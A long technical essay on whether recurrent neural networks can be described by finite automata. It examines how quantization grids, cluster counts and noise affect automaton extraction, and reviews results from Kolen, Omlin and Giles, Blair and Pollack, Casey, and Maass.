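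This example uses only one wheel at one speed, so the objection about pooled speeds does not apply. It also has infinitely many information-processing states, because any two starting angles, however close, eventually fall on opposite sides of a boundary. This happens even though the distance between them never grows.

*Observing Complexity and The Complexity of Observation* (Crutchfield, 1994) reports similar effects of measurement and gives examples of deterministic processes that appear infinitely complex to an observer.

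### Different classes without a contradiction

Replacing every c with l in the record from the wheel with three regions turns a sentence r^n c^m l^k into n r's followed by between 2n − 2 and 2n + 2 l's. This language is context-free, since a machine with a stack can add two markers for each r and allow a difference of up to two at the end. Both records describe the same motion correctly, but the one with two labels contains less information.

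*Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes* (2026) gives a general definition that fits this case. An observer is a function that assigns an observation to each string. One observer is less powerful than another if some function maps the second's observations to the first's. Replacing c with l is one such mapping. The least powerful observer sees the same thing for every string, and the most powerful sees the string itself. The records of the wheel's halves and thirds cannot be ranked this way, because neither determines the other, but an observer who divided the wheel into sixths could work out both.

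Merging labels can lower the class but never raise it, as long as the sentences begin and end in the same places. If a machine recognizes the detailed sentences, a nondeterministic machine of the same class can recognize the merged ones by guessing the original label behind each merged one. Merging can, however, increase the number of states. Dividing the doubling map's interval into quarters gives a machine with two states, but merging the lower three quarters leaves a single cut at 3/4, and the resulting machine needs three states.

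Kolen and Pollack conclude that the class of a physical system is not intrinsic, because it depends on both the system's dynamics and how an observer measures them. This follows from their examples, but they also call the hierarchy of formal languages irrelevant to explaining complexity in physical systems, which seems too strong. Once an observer has settled on the regions, the sampling and the sentences, the class is fixed, and the observer can get it wrong, for example by using thirds and reporting a context-free language.

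They also consider the reply that the wheel's speed and angle together act as a real stack. They reject it because nothing in the wheel can add and remove arbitrary symbols. This test is demanding, since r^n l^n requires only a counter, but the wheel does not count either. Its two runs match because equal angles take equal times, and describing the wheel in terms of a stack would misrepresent why they match.

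### The sampling interval

Jacobsson reports an objection Peter Tiňo made to him in 2006, that Kolen divides time into steps as well as space into regions. The wheel turns continuously, so the number of r's in a run depends on how often the observer looks. Halving the interval between samples roughly doubles every count. A recurrent network, by contrast, runs in discrete steps, one for each input symbol, so its analyst has no sampling interval to choose.

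Jacobsson calls this a potential flaw but thinks the underlying problem remains. A discrete version of a continuous space differs from the original, and different ways of discretizing the space can give different results.

A stronger answer to Tiňo's objection is that the argument does not need continuous time. We can define the rotating point by a rule that adds a fixed fraction of a turn at each step, and its record will be identical to the sampled wheel's. The variable-speed system is already defined step by step. The objection therefore applies to the bicycle wheel illustration but not to the mathematics, where the observer chooses only the regions and the sentences.

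### When the task fixes the inputs and the readout

The wheel receives no input, and its "language" consists of labels that the observer wrote down. By contrast, the language of a network trained to accept or reject strings is the set of input strings it accepts. The task defines the alphabet and where each string ends, and the network's readout determines whether the string is accepted. However the analyst divides the hidden space, this language stays the same.

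*Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) describes a small network whose language class changes with its parameters while the way of observing it stays fixed. The network reads binary strings, and one of its neurons has a real-valued state. An output neuron indicates at set times whether the network accepts the input read so far. For the input 101, the results for the empty string, 1, 10 and 101 come at steps 1, 4, 7 and 10. The network's language is regular for some values of its two adjustable parameters and not context-free for others.

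A second toy network has a single hidden neuron h, which starts at 1. The symbol a multiplies h by 0.4, and the symbol b multiplies it by 2.5, with the result capped at 1. The readout accepts when h is above 0.5. The network therefore accepts a string exactly when each a can be paired with its own later b. This language is context-free but not regular.

The grid procedure returns a finite automaton anyway. With q = 4 and the first-vector rule, the hidden states 1, 0.4 and 0.16 fall into different cells, but 0.064 shares a cell with 0.16. The extracted machine has three states and can count only two unmatched a's. It accepts aaabb, which the network rejects. With q = 100 it can count six, but it misclassifies seven a's followed by six b's.

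Kolen attributes any equivalence between a dynamical system and a finite automaton to the researcher's bias. Bias may explain why an analyst believes that this network is equivalent to the three-state machine, but it can't make them equivalent, and the string aaabb is enough to show that they aren't. Kolen's argument does hold for the sequence of cells that the hidden state visits, because the analyst chose the cells. An analyst who reports the machine class of that sequence as the class of the network is making the mistake Kolen warned about.

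The observer also has some choice in the readout. Lowering the toy network's acceptance threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 makes it also accept strings with one unmatched a, which changes the language but doesn't make it regular. Lowering the threshold to zero makes the network accept every string, which is a regular language. A network that predicts the next word involves more choice, because it produces probabilities and someone has to decide which continuations count as allowed. Its language depends partly on that decision, so it is closer to the wheel than a recognizer is.

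Jacobsson adds that inputs in real applications are finite, so a finite automaton is always possible in principle, though it may not be the most compact description. Like Blair and Pollack, he would judge an extracted automaton by its fidelity, not by whether its class is right. Kolen accepts that the network's dynamics may not matter to someone who trains it only to obtain an automaton and then discards it. Someone who wants to know how the network works can use a suitable grid to find a correct four-state automaton for the toy network that rejects 000, but no finite automaton is correct at any resolution for the one that matches a's with b's.

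## How much do extracted automata change when the quantization changes?

A suitable grid finds the right automaton for the toy network that rejects 000, but no grid does for the one that matches a's with b's. An analyst who has just trained a network does not know which of the two it resembles, but can extract again with a different grid. If the automaton stays the same, the grid is less likely to be responsible for it. When researchers tried this on trained networks, they often got a different automaton.

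### Nine grids for every network

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked how good the automata from the grid procedure are. They generated a random minimal automaton with ten states and used it to label strings of 0s and 1s. Their largest training set had 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, alternating between accepted and rejected ones, and four smaller sets had the first 700, 300, 100 and 50 of these. They trained 125 second-order networks with eight hidden neurons, 25 on each set. Each network started on the shortest strings and got longer ones as it improved.

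They then ran the grid procedure on every network with each q from 2 to 10 and minimized the resulting automata. They discarded any that misclassified a training string, which sometimes happened at q = 2 or 3, and called the rest consistent.

Different quantizations of one network commonly gave different automata that were all consistent with the training strings. In one example, the grids with q = 3, 6 and 8 gave three different minimal automata, each correct on all 1,000 training strings. A language has only one minimal automaton, so these three accept three different languages. The network accepts only one language, so at least two of the automata misdescribe it, and we can't tell which from the training strings.

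Omlin and Giles follow the usual advice and take the first consistent automaton as q increases from 2. In all their experiments, this was also the consistent automaton with the fewest states. They appeal to Occam's razor and suspect that larger automata fit the peculiarities of the training strings. The rule also needs no test set, so every available string can be used for training.

To see whether the rule works, they tested the networks and the automata on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. These are the average error rates:

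| Training strings | Networks | Smallest consistent automata | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With 1,000 training strings, the smallest automata are almost perfect, while the others are about as bad as the networks. The advantage shrinks as the training set gets smaller. At 300 strings, the smallest automata make half as many errors as the others but still get one string in eight wrong. At 50 strings, the others are slightly more accurate, though the confidence intervals overlap, and both kinds still beat the networks, which get more than half the strings wrong. Omlin and Giles conclude that the smallest consistent automaton always outperformed the network and every other extracted automaton, but this does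 not fit their averages for the smallest training set.

The length of the test strings also matters. On all strings of up to 15 symbols, the networks trained on 1,000 strings had an error rate of 0.84 per cent, the smallest automata 0.01 per cent and the other automata 0.18 per cent. Testing only at this length would give an analyst little reason to prefer one grid to another.

One reason a finer grid can give a worse automaton may be the drift of hidden states over long strings, which Omlin and Giles also report. A hidden state that has moved slightly is still in the same cell of a coarse grid, but a finer grid may put it in a new cell with its own recorded transitions. If one of those transitions is wrong, minimization will not repair it.

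### Accuracy without fidelity

The networks and automata in this experiment only accept or reject, so a network and an automaton disagree on a string exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Omlin and Giles did not measure how faithful the automata were to the networks, but the error rates allow a rough estimate. If a network is wrong on 4.59 per cent of the long strings and its automaton on 0.02 per cent, they must disagree on between 4.57 and 4.61 per cent, so the automaton reproduces almost none of the network's mistakes.

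The other consistent automata were wrong about as often as the networks, but not necessarily on the same strings. Given the published error rates, they could disagree with the networks on anywhere from about 0.2 per cent to 9 per cent of strings. At 0.2 per cent they would be excellent descriptions of the networks, but at 9 per cent they would be worse descriptions than the smallest automata.

Given enough training strings, the smallest-machine rule therefore recovers the target language well, but it doesn't show what the network does. It uses the network only to generate candidate automata, then selects among them by the training strings and the order of the grids. Suppose a network has learned the ten-state language except that it wrongly accepts strings with a very long run of 0s. A fine grid might produce a larger automaton that includes this error. But the ten-state automaton from a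 coarser grid already fits the training strings, so the rule would stop before reaching the larger one, which is too early by Jacobsson's standard of fidelity.

A more extreme case appears in experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained second-order networks on the seven Tomita languages, one of which consists of the binary strings without 000. After 40 passes through the training data, their network for this language classified every test string of up to 15 symbols correctly. On strings of 200 symbols it was right less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas the automaton they extracted from it was right on all of them. (The heading of their table calls these figures errors, but the text treats them as accuracies, and only that reading makes sense.)

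A random string of 200 symbols almost certainly contains 000, so the network was accepting nearly all the strings that it should have rejected. The automaton has a rejecting state that it never leaves, but the network evidently had no equivalent. The two disagree on more than 99 per cent of these strings. The automaton describes the grammar perfectly, but using it to predict the network's outputs on long strings would almost always give the wrong answer.

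Wang and colleagues also extracted two incorrect automata from networks with only nine hidden neurons. The networks classified all the short test strings correctly, while the automata classified 93 and 98 per cent correctly, so here too the automata differed from their networks. But the automata were more accurate than the networks on strings of 20 to 200 symbols. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because most long strings fall outside the target languages, and the incorrect automata reject most of them. An automaton can therefore outperform its network partly because of the mix of strings in the test.

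### Raising the resolution

Omlin and Giles stopped at the coarsest grid that fitted the training set. To test whether a network's language is regular at all, Blair and Pollack made the grid much finer than the training data required and checked whether the minimized machine settled or kept growing.

The two toy networks show the idea. Under the first-vector rule, the grid procedure gives minimal automata of these sizes:

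| q | Rejects 000 | Matches a's with b's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 states | 3 states |
| 100 | 4 states | 7 states |
| 200 | 4 states | 7 states |
| 500 | 4 states | 8 states |
| 10,000 | 4 states | 12 states |

Minimization merges the extra cells in the first network, but in the second a finer grid keeps separating more numbers of unmatched a's.

Blair and Pollack applied the test to networks with two hidden neurons, whose hidden space is a square. They replaced the square with a 200 × 200 lattice and rounded every new hidden state to the nearest lattice point. After collecting all the points the network could reach from its starting state, they minimized the resulting automaton. They repeated this with a 500 × 500 lattice. If the minimized automata are the same size at both resolutions, this suggests that the language is regular, while vastly different sizes suggest that it is not.

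They trained one network for each of the seven Tomita languages on Tomita's small published example sets, which have between 15 and 24 strings per language. The automaton sizes below come from networks that had already learned their examples. The column on further training gives its outcome for the networks whose extracted automata grew.

| Language | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | After further training | States needed |
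|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only 1s | 2 | 2 | | 2 |
| 2: repetitions of 10 | 341 | 881 | never settled | 3 |
| 3: no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 272 | 808 | never settled | 5 |
| 4: no 000 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 at both | 4 |
| 5: even numbers of 0s and of 1s | 21 | 7 | | 4 |
| 6: numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 at both | 3 |
| 7: 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 264 | 806 | never settled | 5 |

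Five of the seven networks had thus fitted examples of a regular language by learning what looks like a non-regular one. With more training, two of them became regular, but the other three still looked non-regular after 10,000 passes through the data. Infinitely many languages fit any finite set of examples, and Blair and Pollack suggest that a non-regular one may be easier for a small network to learn. They expect that more comprehensive training sets might prevent this.

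At the finer resolution, the automaton extracted from the network for strings without 000 had 2,564 states after 371 passes and four after the 372nd. The weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004. The two versions of the network behave almost identically on short strings, so a coarse grid might well have given the same four-state automaton for both. That automaton would have been correct only for the later version, and an analyst who used only the coarse grid could not have known whether it was correct.

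This is the test's main advantage over the smallest-machine rule, which returns a finite automaton in either case. But the test compares only two resolutions. The machine for language 5 shrank from 21 states to 7 at the finer resolution. Blair and Pollack took the decrease as a sign that the language is regular and that only a high resolution can detect this. That is plausible, but a third, finer lattice would have shown whether the size stays at 7.

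Agreement between resolutions can also be misleading. In the toy network that matches a's with b's, doubling the resolution from q = 100 to q = 200 leaves the seven-state automaton unchanged, and increasing it to q = 500 adds only one state. The hidden states for successive numbers of unmatched a's get closer together near zero, so separating each additional one requires a grid about 2.5 times finer. The test would detect this only over a much wider range of resolutions. Conversely, a network that implements a very large finite automaton may look non-regular because neither grid is fine enough to distinguish all its states.

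Blair and Pollack call their computations strong empirical evidence, not a proof. They also do not claim that the method is efficient in higher dimensions. With ten hidden neurons, a lattice of 200 points per axis has about 10²³ points, although a network might reach only a small fraction of them.

### Varying the number of clusters

In their 2017 study, Wang and colleagues varied K, the number of clusters in k-means. For each Tomita language, they trained ten second-order networks, each with its own random starting hidden state, and ran k-means on each network with every K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language. They counted an extraction as a success only if the automaton classified every test string correctly.

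On average, 75 per cent of the extractions succeeded, from 50 per cent for language 3 to 100 per cent for language 1. Most of the failures occurred at small values of K: below K = 8, the automata for most of the languages were inaccurate and varied widely from run to run. Some of these failures were unavoidable, since language 3 needs five states and an extraction with three or four clusters cannot produce that many. Larger values of K gave better and more consistent results.

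With k-means, it is therefore better to choose a generous K and let minimization merge the surplus, which is nearly the opposite of Omlin and Giles's advice to use the coarsest grid that fits. One reason may be how the two methods record transitions. Under the grid's first-vector rule, each additional cell is another chance for an unrepresentative vector to set a transition. Wang and colleagues instead counted the transitions of all the recorded hidden states in a cluster and kept the most frequent one. They also found that the surplus clusters mostly collect outliers.

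They present their results as an answer to Kolen and report that extraction is very insensitive to the initial conditions of the hidden layer. But their ten starting states belong to ten separately trained networks. Training can adapt the weights to almost any starting state, so similar results across the ten networks show that training and extraction together are repeatable. Kolen's argument concerns two nearby hidden states in one network with fixed weights. To test it, they would have had to perturb a hidden state after training and track both the original and the perturbed state.

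Keeping only the most frequent transition also hides how much transitions vary within a cluster. The extracted automaton is the same whether 99 per cent of the cluster's hidden states move to the same next cluster on a given symbol or only 55 per cent do.

A companion paper, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), extended the experiment to other kinds of network, including LSTMs and GRUs. All of them reached perfect accuracy on their training strings, and the LSTMs and GRUs did so fastest. The researchers again ran 130 extractions for each kind of network and each language, using different starting states and values of K.

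On languages 5 and 6, the only networks that gave any correct automata were second-order networks and a related type that also multiplies hidden activations by inputs, so LSTMs and GRUs gave none. On the other languages, every kind of network gave some correct automata, but most success rates were 50 per cent or lower, except on language 1. Average accuracy could be high even when few automata were correct. For language 2, automata from plain recurrent networks averaged close to 100 per cent accuracy, but only about 10 per cent of them were correct.

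In languages 5 and 6, a small mistake is likely to produce the wrong answer. Changing any one symbol of an accepted string in language 5 makes it unacceptable, so the network has to keep track of every symbol. The LSTMs and GRUs had done this on the training strings, so Wang and colleagues were surprised that extraction failed. They suggest that the states of these networks may not form separate regions in space, in which case k-means, which groups vectors by distance, could not find them. They also suggest that the gates may act as decoders that tell the states apart.

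Extraction may also have failed on the LSTMs because an LSTM carries a second vector, the cell state, alongside its output, and the paper describes clustering only the hidden layer's values. Two moments with similar hidden vectors but different cell states would then fall into one cluster, although the network could later treat them differently. This cannot be the whole explanation, because extraction also failed on GRUs, which have no separate cell state.

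### Grids in large networks

The grid procedure has a more basic problem with larger networks, called state explosion. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons, so with 100 neurons even the coarsest grid (q = 2) has about 10³⁰ cells. Giles and colleagues could ignore this because their small networks reached only a fraction of the cells.

That fraction depends on how tightly the hidden states cluster. Suppose 20 of the 100 neurons have activations close to one half, and each may fall on either side of it when the network returns to the same information-processing state. That state can then occupy up to 2²⁰ cells, just over a million. Minimization could in principle merge these cells, but only after the search had visited them all and recorded their transitions correctly.

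Wang and colleagues used k-means in their 2017 paper and described the exponential growth as a drawback of the grid. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, cites that paper for the claim that state explosion is unavoidable in LSTMs and GRUs. The 2017 paper tested only second-order networks and does not show this, but Marzouk's own experiments come closer. Marzouk trained networks with 50, 100 and 150 hidden units on Tomita languages, five times per configuration, and compared the grid with k-means at K = 15.

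The grid procedure ran out of memory on every LSTM and GRU with 100 or 150 units. On those with 50 units, it finished but never recovered the target automaton. It finished on plain and second-order networks with 150 units, so the number of units alone does not explain the crashes. LSTMs and GRUs may spread their hidden states over more grid cells than simpler networks of the same size. Even when the procedure finished, it almost always failed to recover the target, and its best result was one success in five runs, for two kinds of 50-unit network on language 1.

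K-means did much better but also did worse as the networks grew. For LSTMs trained on strings without 000, it recovered the target in four of five runs with 50 units, two with 100 and one with 150. A method that revises its partition when the network's behaviour contradicts it succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of runs across all the networks. Each configuration had five runs, so one run changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, and small differences are weak evidence.

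Like Omlin and Giles's error rates, these success rates measure recovery of the target language, so they do not show how well the automata describe the networks. Marzouk accepted any network with more than 85 per cent accuracy on test strings. If a network misclassifies one string in ten, a perfectly faithful automaton would differ from the target and count as a failure, and one without the network's errors would count as a success.

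## Under what conditions does a network really contain a finite automaton?

Repeating an extraction with other grids or other numbers of clusters shows how much the result depends on the quantization, but it can't tell us which automaton, if any, correctly describes the network. For that we need a definition that does not mention extraction. Forcada gives one in *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network). A network behaves as a given automaton if all of these conditions hold:

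1. Every state of the automaton has its own region of the hidden space. The regions do not overlap, and they need not fill the space.
2. Every input symbol has its own input vector, and every output symbol has its own region of output values, again without overlap.
3. The network's initial hidden state lies in the region of the automaton's start state.
4. If a symbol takes the automaton from state q_j to state q_i, the network's update on that symbol takes every point of region X_j into region X_i.
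5. The readout takes every point of a state's region into the region for that state's output.

The fourth condition is f_k(X_j) ⊆ X_i, where f_k is the update on the k-th symbol. Together, the conditions guarantee that the network and the automaton agree on strings of any length, because the network starts in the correct region, each symbol takes it to the next correct region, and the readout gives the correct output in each region.

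Hidden states in the same region may move apart, even chaotically, as long as they all move to the same next region. Kolen's three-neuron network doesn't meet this condition for any region that contains a small ball of its hidden states, because at some later step some states in the ball give one output and the rest give the other.

The conditions do not restrict the shape of the regions. If a network's behaviour is regular, its information-processing states always satisfy the conditions, since hidden states with the same future outputs still share them after reading the same next symbol. But these regions could be so finely intermixed that no grid would separate them. Whether extraction can succeed therefore depends on the regions' size and separation.

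### A memory with one neuron

A network with a single hidden neuron is enough to see the conditions at work:

h' = tanh(2h + 3u)

The input u is +1 (set), −1 (reset) or 0 (hold). The output is 1 if h is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The network should store whether the last nonzero input was a set, however many holds follow it.

Let the "on" region be [0.76, 1] and the "off" region [−1, −0.76]. Since tanh always increases, the end points of an interval determine where the whole interval goes:

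| Input | On region goes to | Off region goes to |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.9998 to 0.9999 | 0.762 to 0.901 |
| 0 | 0.909 to 0.964 | −0.964 to −0.909 |
| −1 | −0.901 to −0.762 | −0.9999 to −0.9998 |

Every interval in the table lies inside one of the two regions, so a network that starts at h = −1 behaves exactly as a two-state automaton. A single cut anywhere between −0.76 and 0.76 gives the same machine. The grid procedure also finds it for every q ≥ 2. The gap between the regions is 1.52 wide and the cells are at most 1 wide, so no cell contains states from both regions, and minimization merges any surplus cells.

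The memory also tolerates noise. Suppose noise shifts h by up to 0.1 in either direction after every update. The regions then have to be larger, but [0.56, 1.1] and its mirror image still satisfy the conditions. The tightest case is a set that arrives when h is −1.1. The update gives tanh(0.8), about 0.664, and the worst noise lowers this to 0.564, which is just inside the "on" region.

This tolerance has a limit. If the noise can reach 0.3 and always pushes downwards, a network in the "on" state drifts across zero after 12 holds.

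### The same neuron with another readout

Now raise the output threshold from 0 to 0.93 and leave the update alone. After a long reset, a set brings h only to about 0.76. One hold raises it to 0.91 and another to 0.95, so the output becomes 1 only two steps after the set. If the set comes immediately after a reset that followed an "on" state, h starts higher and a single hold is enough. Working through all the cases gives a minimal automaton with five states:

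| State | Values of h | On 0 | On +1 | On −1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | above 0.93 | On | On | Just off | 1 |
| One step short | 0.829 to 0.93 | On | On | Just off | 0 |
| Two steps short | 0.76 to 0.829 | One step short | On | Just off | 0 |
| Just off | −0.907 to −0.76 | Off | One step short | Off | 0 |
| Off | below −0.907 | Off | Two steps short | Off | 0 |

The extra states count the steps since the last set and record whether a reset has just happened. The cut at zero still divides the hidden space into two regions that map into each other, but the upper region now gives both outputs, which violates the fifth condition. Such a partition therefore does not determine the machine by itself, because the machine also depends on what the readout distinguishes.

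Without noise, the five-state automaton is exactly right for strings of any length. But the inputs +1, +1, −1, 0, +1, 0 leave h at about 0.9296, so noise of 0.001 would be enough to change the output. The two-state machine tolerates noise more than a hundred times as large.

### Casey's theorem

The main theorem on the subject assumes this kind of tolerance. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network robustly performing a finite-state computation must organize its hidden space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. The computation is robust if, for some distance ε > 0, the network gives the automaton's output on strings of any length even when worst-case noise moves the hidden state by up to ε after every step.

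By the theorem, the network has a separate closed region, with nonempty interior, for each state of the minimal automaton. To see why, let R_q contain every hidden state the network could reach, under any possible noise, after reading a string that takes the automaton to state q.

1. Two of these sets cannot share a point. In a minimal automaton, some continuation gives different outputs from any two different states. If the network could be at the same point in both cases, it would give the same output after that continuation, which would be wrong in one of them.
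2. Each set has an interior, because wherever an update lands, the noise can move the hidden state to any point within ε. (For the start state, we let noise act on the initial vector too.)
3. Each set maps inside the next one with a margin of ε, again because the noise could have added that much.
4. The sets cannot come arbitrarily close to one another. The update is continuous, so two sufficiently close hidden states would land within ε of each other, and noise could then merge them. This also requires a gap between the output values that count as accepting and rejecting.

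So robust behaviour implies Forcada's conditions, with room to spare.

It also implies that every loop in the automaton's diagram has an attractor in the network. If a string of inputs takes the automaton from a state back to itself, the corresponding updates map that state's region strictly inside itself, so repeating the string drives the hidden state towards an attractor within the region. In the one-neuron memory, h approaches 0.958 under repeated holds in the "on" state and 0.9999 under repeated sets, while alternating resets and sets bring it back to 0.858 after every set. All three values belong to the same state, so an analyst who treated each attractor as a separate state would find too many states until minimization merged them.

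Extraction depends on the gap between regions. Blair and Pollack cite Casey's result that if a network robustly models an automaton, the grid procedure will find it at a fine enough resolution. Once every cell is smaller than the gap, no cell can contain states from two regions, so any vector represents its cell correctly. With N neurons whose activations run from 0 to 1, a cell has a diagonal of √N/q, so the grid is fine enough for a gap of d if q exceeds √N/d. For ten neurons and a gap of 0.1, q = 32 is enough. A coarser grid may also work, but this is not guaranteed, and an analyst of a trained network does not know d.

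### Noise and the number of states

Casey also drew a corollary that networks with noise in their hidden states can carry out only finite-state computations, but his first proof was wrong. Maass and Orponen (1997), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, pointed out that it relied on the false claim that a closed and bounded set can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with nonempty interior. The interval from 0 to 1, for example, contains infinitely many, such as the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. They also objected that the proof assumed from the start that the language was regular, which is what it was supposed to prove. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, accepted that the proof was incorrect and gave a new one.

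The idea still works if we account for the size of the regions. Each region must contain a whole ball of radius ε, not just some interior, and only finitely many separate balls of that size fit into a bounded space. The number of classes of equivalent strings is therefore finite, which makes the language regular. This also gives a rough upper bound on the number of states. With noise of 0.1, the one-neuron memory stays between −1.1 and 1.1 and needs an interval at least 0.2 long for each state, so it can have at most 11 states, whatever its weights.

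The network that matches a's with b's can count only so far under noise. Its hidden state is 0.064 after three unmatched a's and about 0.026 after four. Noise of 0.1 is enough to confuse these two values, and smaller noise has the same effect at a larger number of a's.

Maass and Orponen proved a more general result, which requires only that the output be correct with a probability some fixed amount above one half. This weaker requirement matters because Gaussian noise can move the network from any hidden state to any other, which makes perfect reliability impossible. If the noise has a probability density that satisfies a mild smoothness condition, the network can recognize only regular languages, however slight the noise and however precise the weights. Their proof tracks the probability distribution over hidden states instead of a single state. If two strings lead to nearly the same distribution,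 no continuation can separate them reliably, and smooth noise allows only finitely many distributions that differ enough to be separated.

They also showed that this limit is in one sense the best possible, because for every regular language, some network recognizes it with perfect reliability as long as the noise never moves any neuron by more than some small fixed amount.

The harm noise does depends on how easily the old hidden state can be recovered from the new one, as well as on how far the noise moves it. Maass and Orponen compare noise that sends a value x to somewhere very near −x with noise that sends it to an arbitrary value in a wider neighbourhood of x. The first can move x much further but does less harm, because x is still easy to recover.

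If the noise can occasionally move a hidden state a long way, the network can recognize far fewer languages. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a network with Gaussian noise can recognize only definite languages. In a definite language, the last r symbols, for some fixed r, decide whether a string longer than r belongs. Such a network can recognize the strings that end with 0 but not those that begin with 0, even if its designer chooses the size of the noise. The one-neuron memory fails too, because any number of hold inputs may follow the last set input.

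Noise erases a little of the network's past at each step. With Gaussian noise, there is a constant c > 0 such that, wherever the network was before, it has at least probability c of landing at a point drawn from one fixed distribution. Each shared input symbol therefore multiplies the difference between any two distributions over hidden states by at most 1 − c. If two strings end in the same r symbols, their acceptance probabilities differ by at most (1 − c)^r. Reliable recognition needs a gap between the acceptance probabilities of accepted and rejected strings, so once (1 − c)^r is smaller than that gap, the network must accept both strings or reject both.

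The theorem does not specify how long forgetting takes. If the network must be right 90 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.8. With c = 0.01, strings that share their last 23 symbols must then get the same verdict, but with c = 10⁻⁶ they must share about the last 223,000. On shorter strings, a network could remember its first symbol quite well. An extracted automaton with a permanent memory state might therefore describe the network very well in practice, although strictly speaking the network has no such state.

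The theorems cover only networks that recognize a language reliably despite noise, so they don't show that a chaotic network is a finite automaton. The doubling map, for example, soon magnifies any noise until its output is unpredictable, so in this sense it recognizes no language.

### Building an automaton into a network

For every finite automaton, we can write down the weights of a network that satisfies the conditions. Omlin and Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, show how to do this for second-order networks with sigmoid neurons. For an automaton with n states, the network has n + 1 neurons, one for each state and one for the output. The neuron for the current state is close to 1, and the other state neurons are close to 0.

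If a symbol takes the automaton from q_j to q_i, the weight from neuron j to neuron i for that symbol is H. If the symbol takes the automaton out of q_j, the weight from neuron j to itself is −H, which switches neuron j off. The weight to the output neuron is H if the new state is accepting and −H otherwise. Each neuron has a bias of −H/2, so it switches on when its input is above one half.

The difficulty is that a sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1. With H = 8, a neuron that should be off has a value of about 0.018, and this passes to the neurons it connects to. Omlin and Giles consider a worst case in which n neurons that should be off all leak into the same neuron, at every step. The leak then follows the rule

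leak' = 1 / (1 + exp((H/2)(1 − 2n · leak)))

starting from 0. With H = 8 and n = 2, it rises from 0.018 through 0.024 and 0.026 and settles at about 0.028, which does no damage. With n = 4, it goes through 0.018, 0.032, 0.048, 0.078 and 0.18 to 0.86, and neurons that should be off have switched on. A larger H prevents this. For any automaton, some finite value of H keeps the low values low and the high values high for ever, so the network classifies strings of any length correctly.

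Omlin and Giles tested the recipe on a random automaton with 100 states, using 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. The network did poorly at small values of H, improved dramatically between 5 and 6, and made no errors above 6.3. This is much better than expected from the worst-case analysis, because with real automata, many neurons seldom leak into one.

Forcada and Carrasco (2001), in *Finite-state computation in analog neural networks*, report the smallest values of H that guarantee stability for a similar construction. H has to be just above 2 for two states, 3.113 for three, 4.863 for ten and 6.224 for thirty, so a stable automaton does not require extreme weights. They add that large weights make the gradients used in training very small, which may partly explain why stable behaviour is hard to learn. The construction proves that such weights exist but gives no evidence that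 ordinary training will reach them.

### Checking an unknown network

Casey's theorem assumes that a network robustly behaves like a finite automaton, and deduces regions of state space from that behaviour. A trained network may not behave this way, and the grid procedure returns an automaton whether or not it does, so a successful extraction can't show that the theorem applies.

By Forcada's conditions, the automaton is correct for strings of every length if we can find regions and prove that each maps inside the next. For one neuron we only had to check the end points of intervals, but for a hundred we would need to bound where an entire region goes. Recorded hidden states don't provide that bound. They can only refute a proposed set of regions, which happens if two states from one region land in different regions on the same input symbol.

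Blair and Pollack describe another exact check, which applies the splitting steps of minimization to the hidden states that the network can reach. At each stage, an arrow for a symbol runs from one set to another if that symbol moves any hidden state in the first set into the second. If no set has two outgoing arrows for the same symbol, the diagram is deterministic, no further splits will occur, and Blair and Pollack prove that it models the network exactly. For the one-neuron memory with its threshold at zero, the accepting and rejecting sets already give a deterministic diagram. With the threshold at 0.93, two rounds of splitting produce the five states. But for trained networks, Blair and Pollack's lattice only approximates these sets, so the proof does not apply.

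Testing a network on strings can fail to reveal that one of its states slowly fades. Suppose that a hold in the one-neuron memory adds a small constant c, so that h' = tanh(2h + c). At c = −0.53, the "on" state still has an attractor. At about −0.533, that attractor meets an unstable fixed point and both vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* identifies this bifurcation as the most typical way for a new fixed point to appear in networks with two recurrent neurons. At −0.54 the attractor is gone, but h drifts so slowly past where it was that the output stays at 1 for about 40 holds. The network would therefore look like a perfect two-state memory when tested on strings of 15 symbols.

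If we knew that a network was robust against noise of a certain size, a finite test could show whether it implements a given automaton. Two different automata with m and n states always disagree on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. The one-neuron memory has at most 11 states under noise of 0.1, so to confirm the two-state machine we would need to try all 265,720 strings of up to 11 symbols. With ten neurons, the same count allows more than ten billion states even under noise of 0.05, and the strings become far too long to test exhaustively. The test also assumes the robustness that we wanted to establish.

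In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that, for one important class of networks, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a network is equivalent to a given probabilistic finite automaton. Networks in this class assign a weight to each string, as a language model does, and their neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

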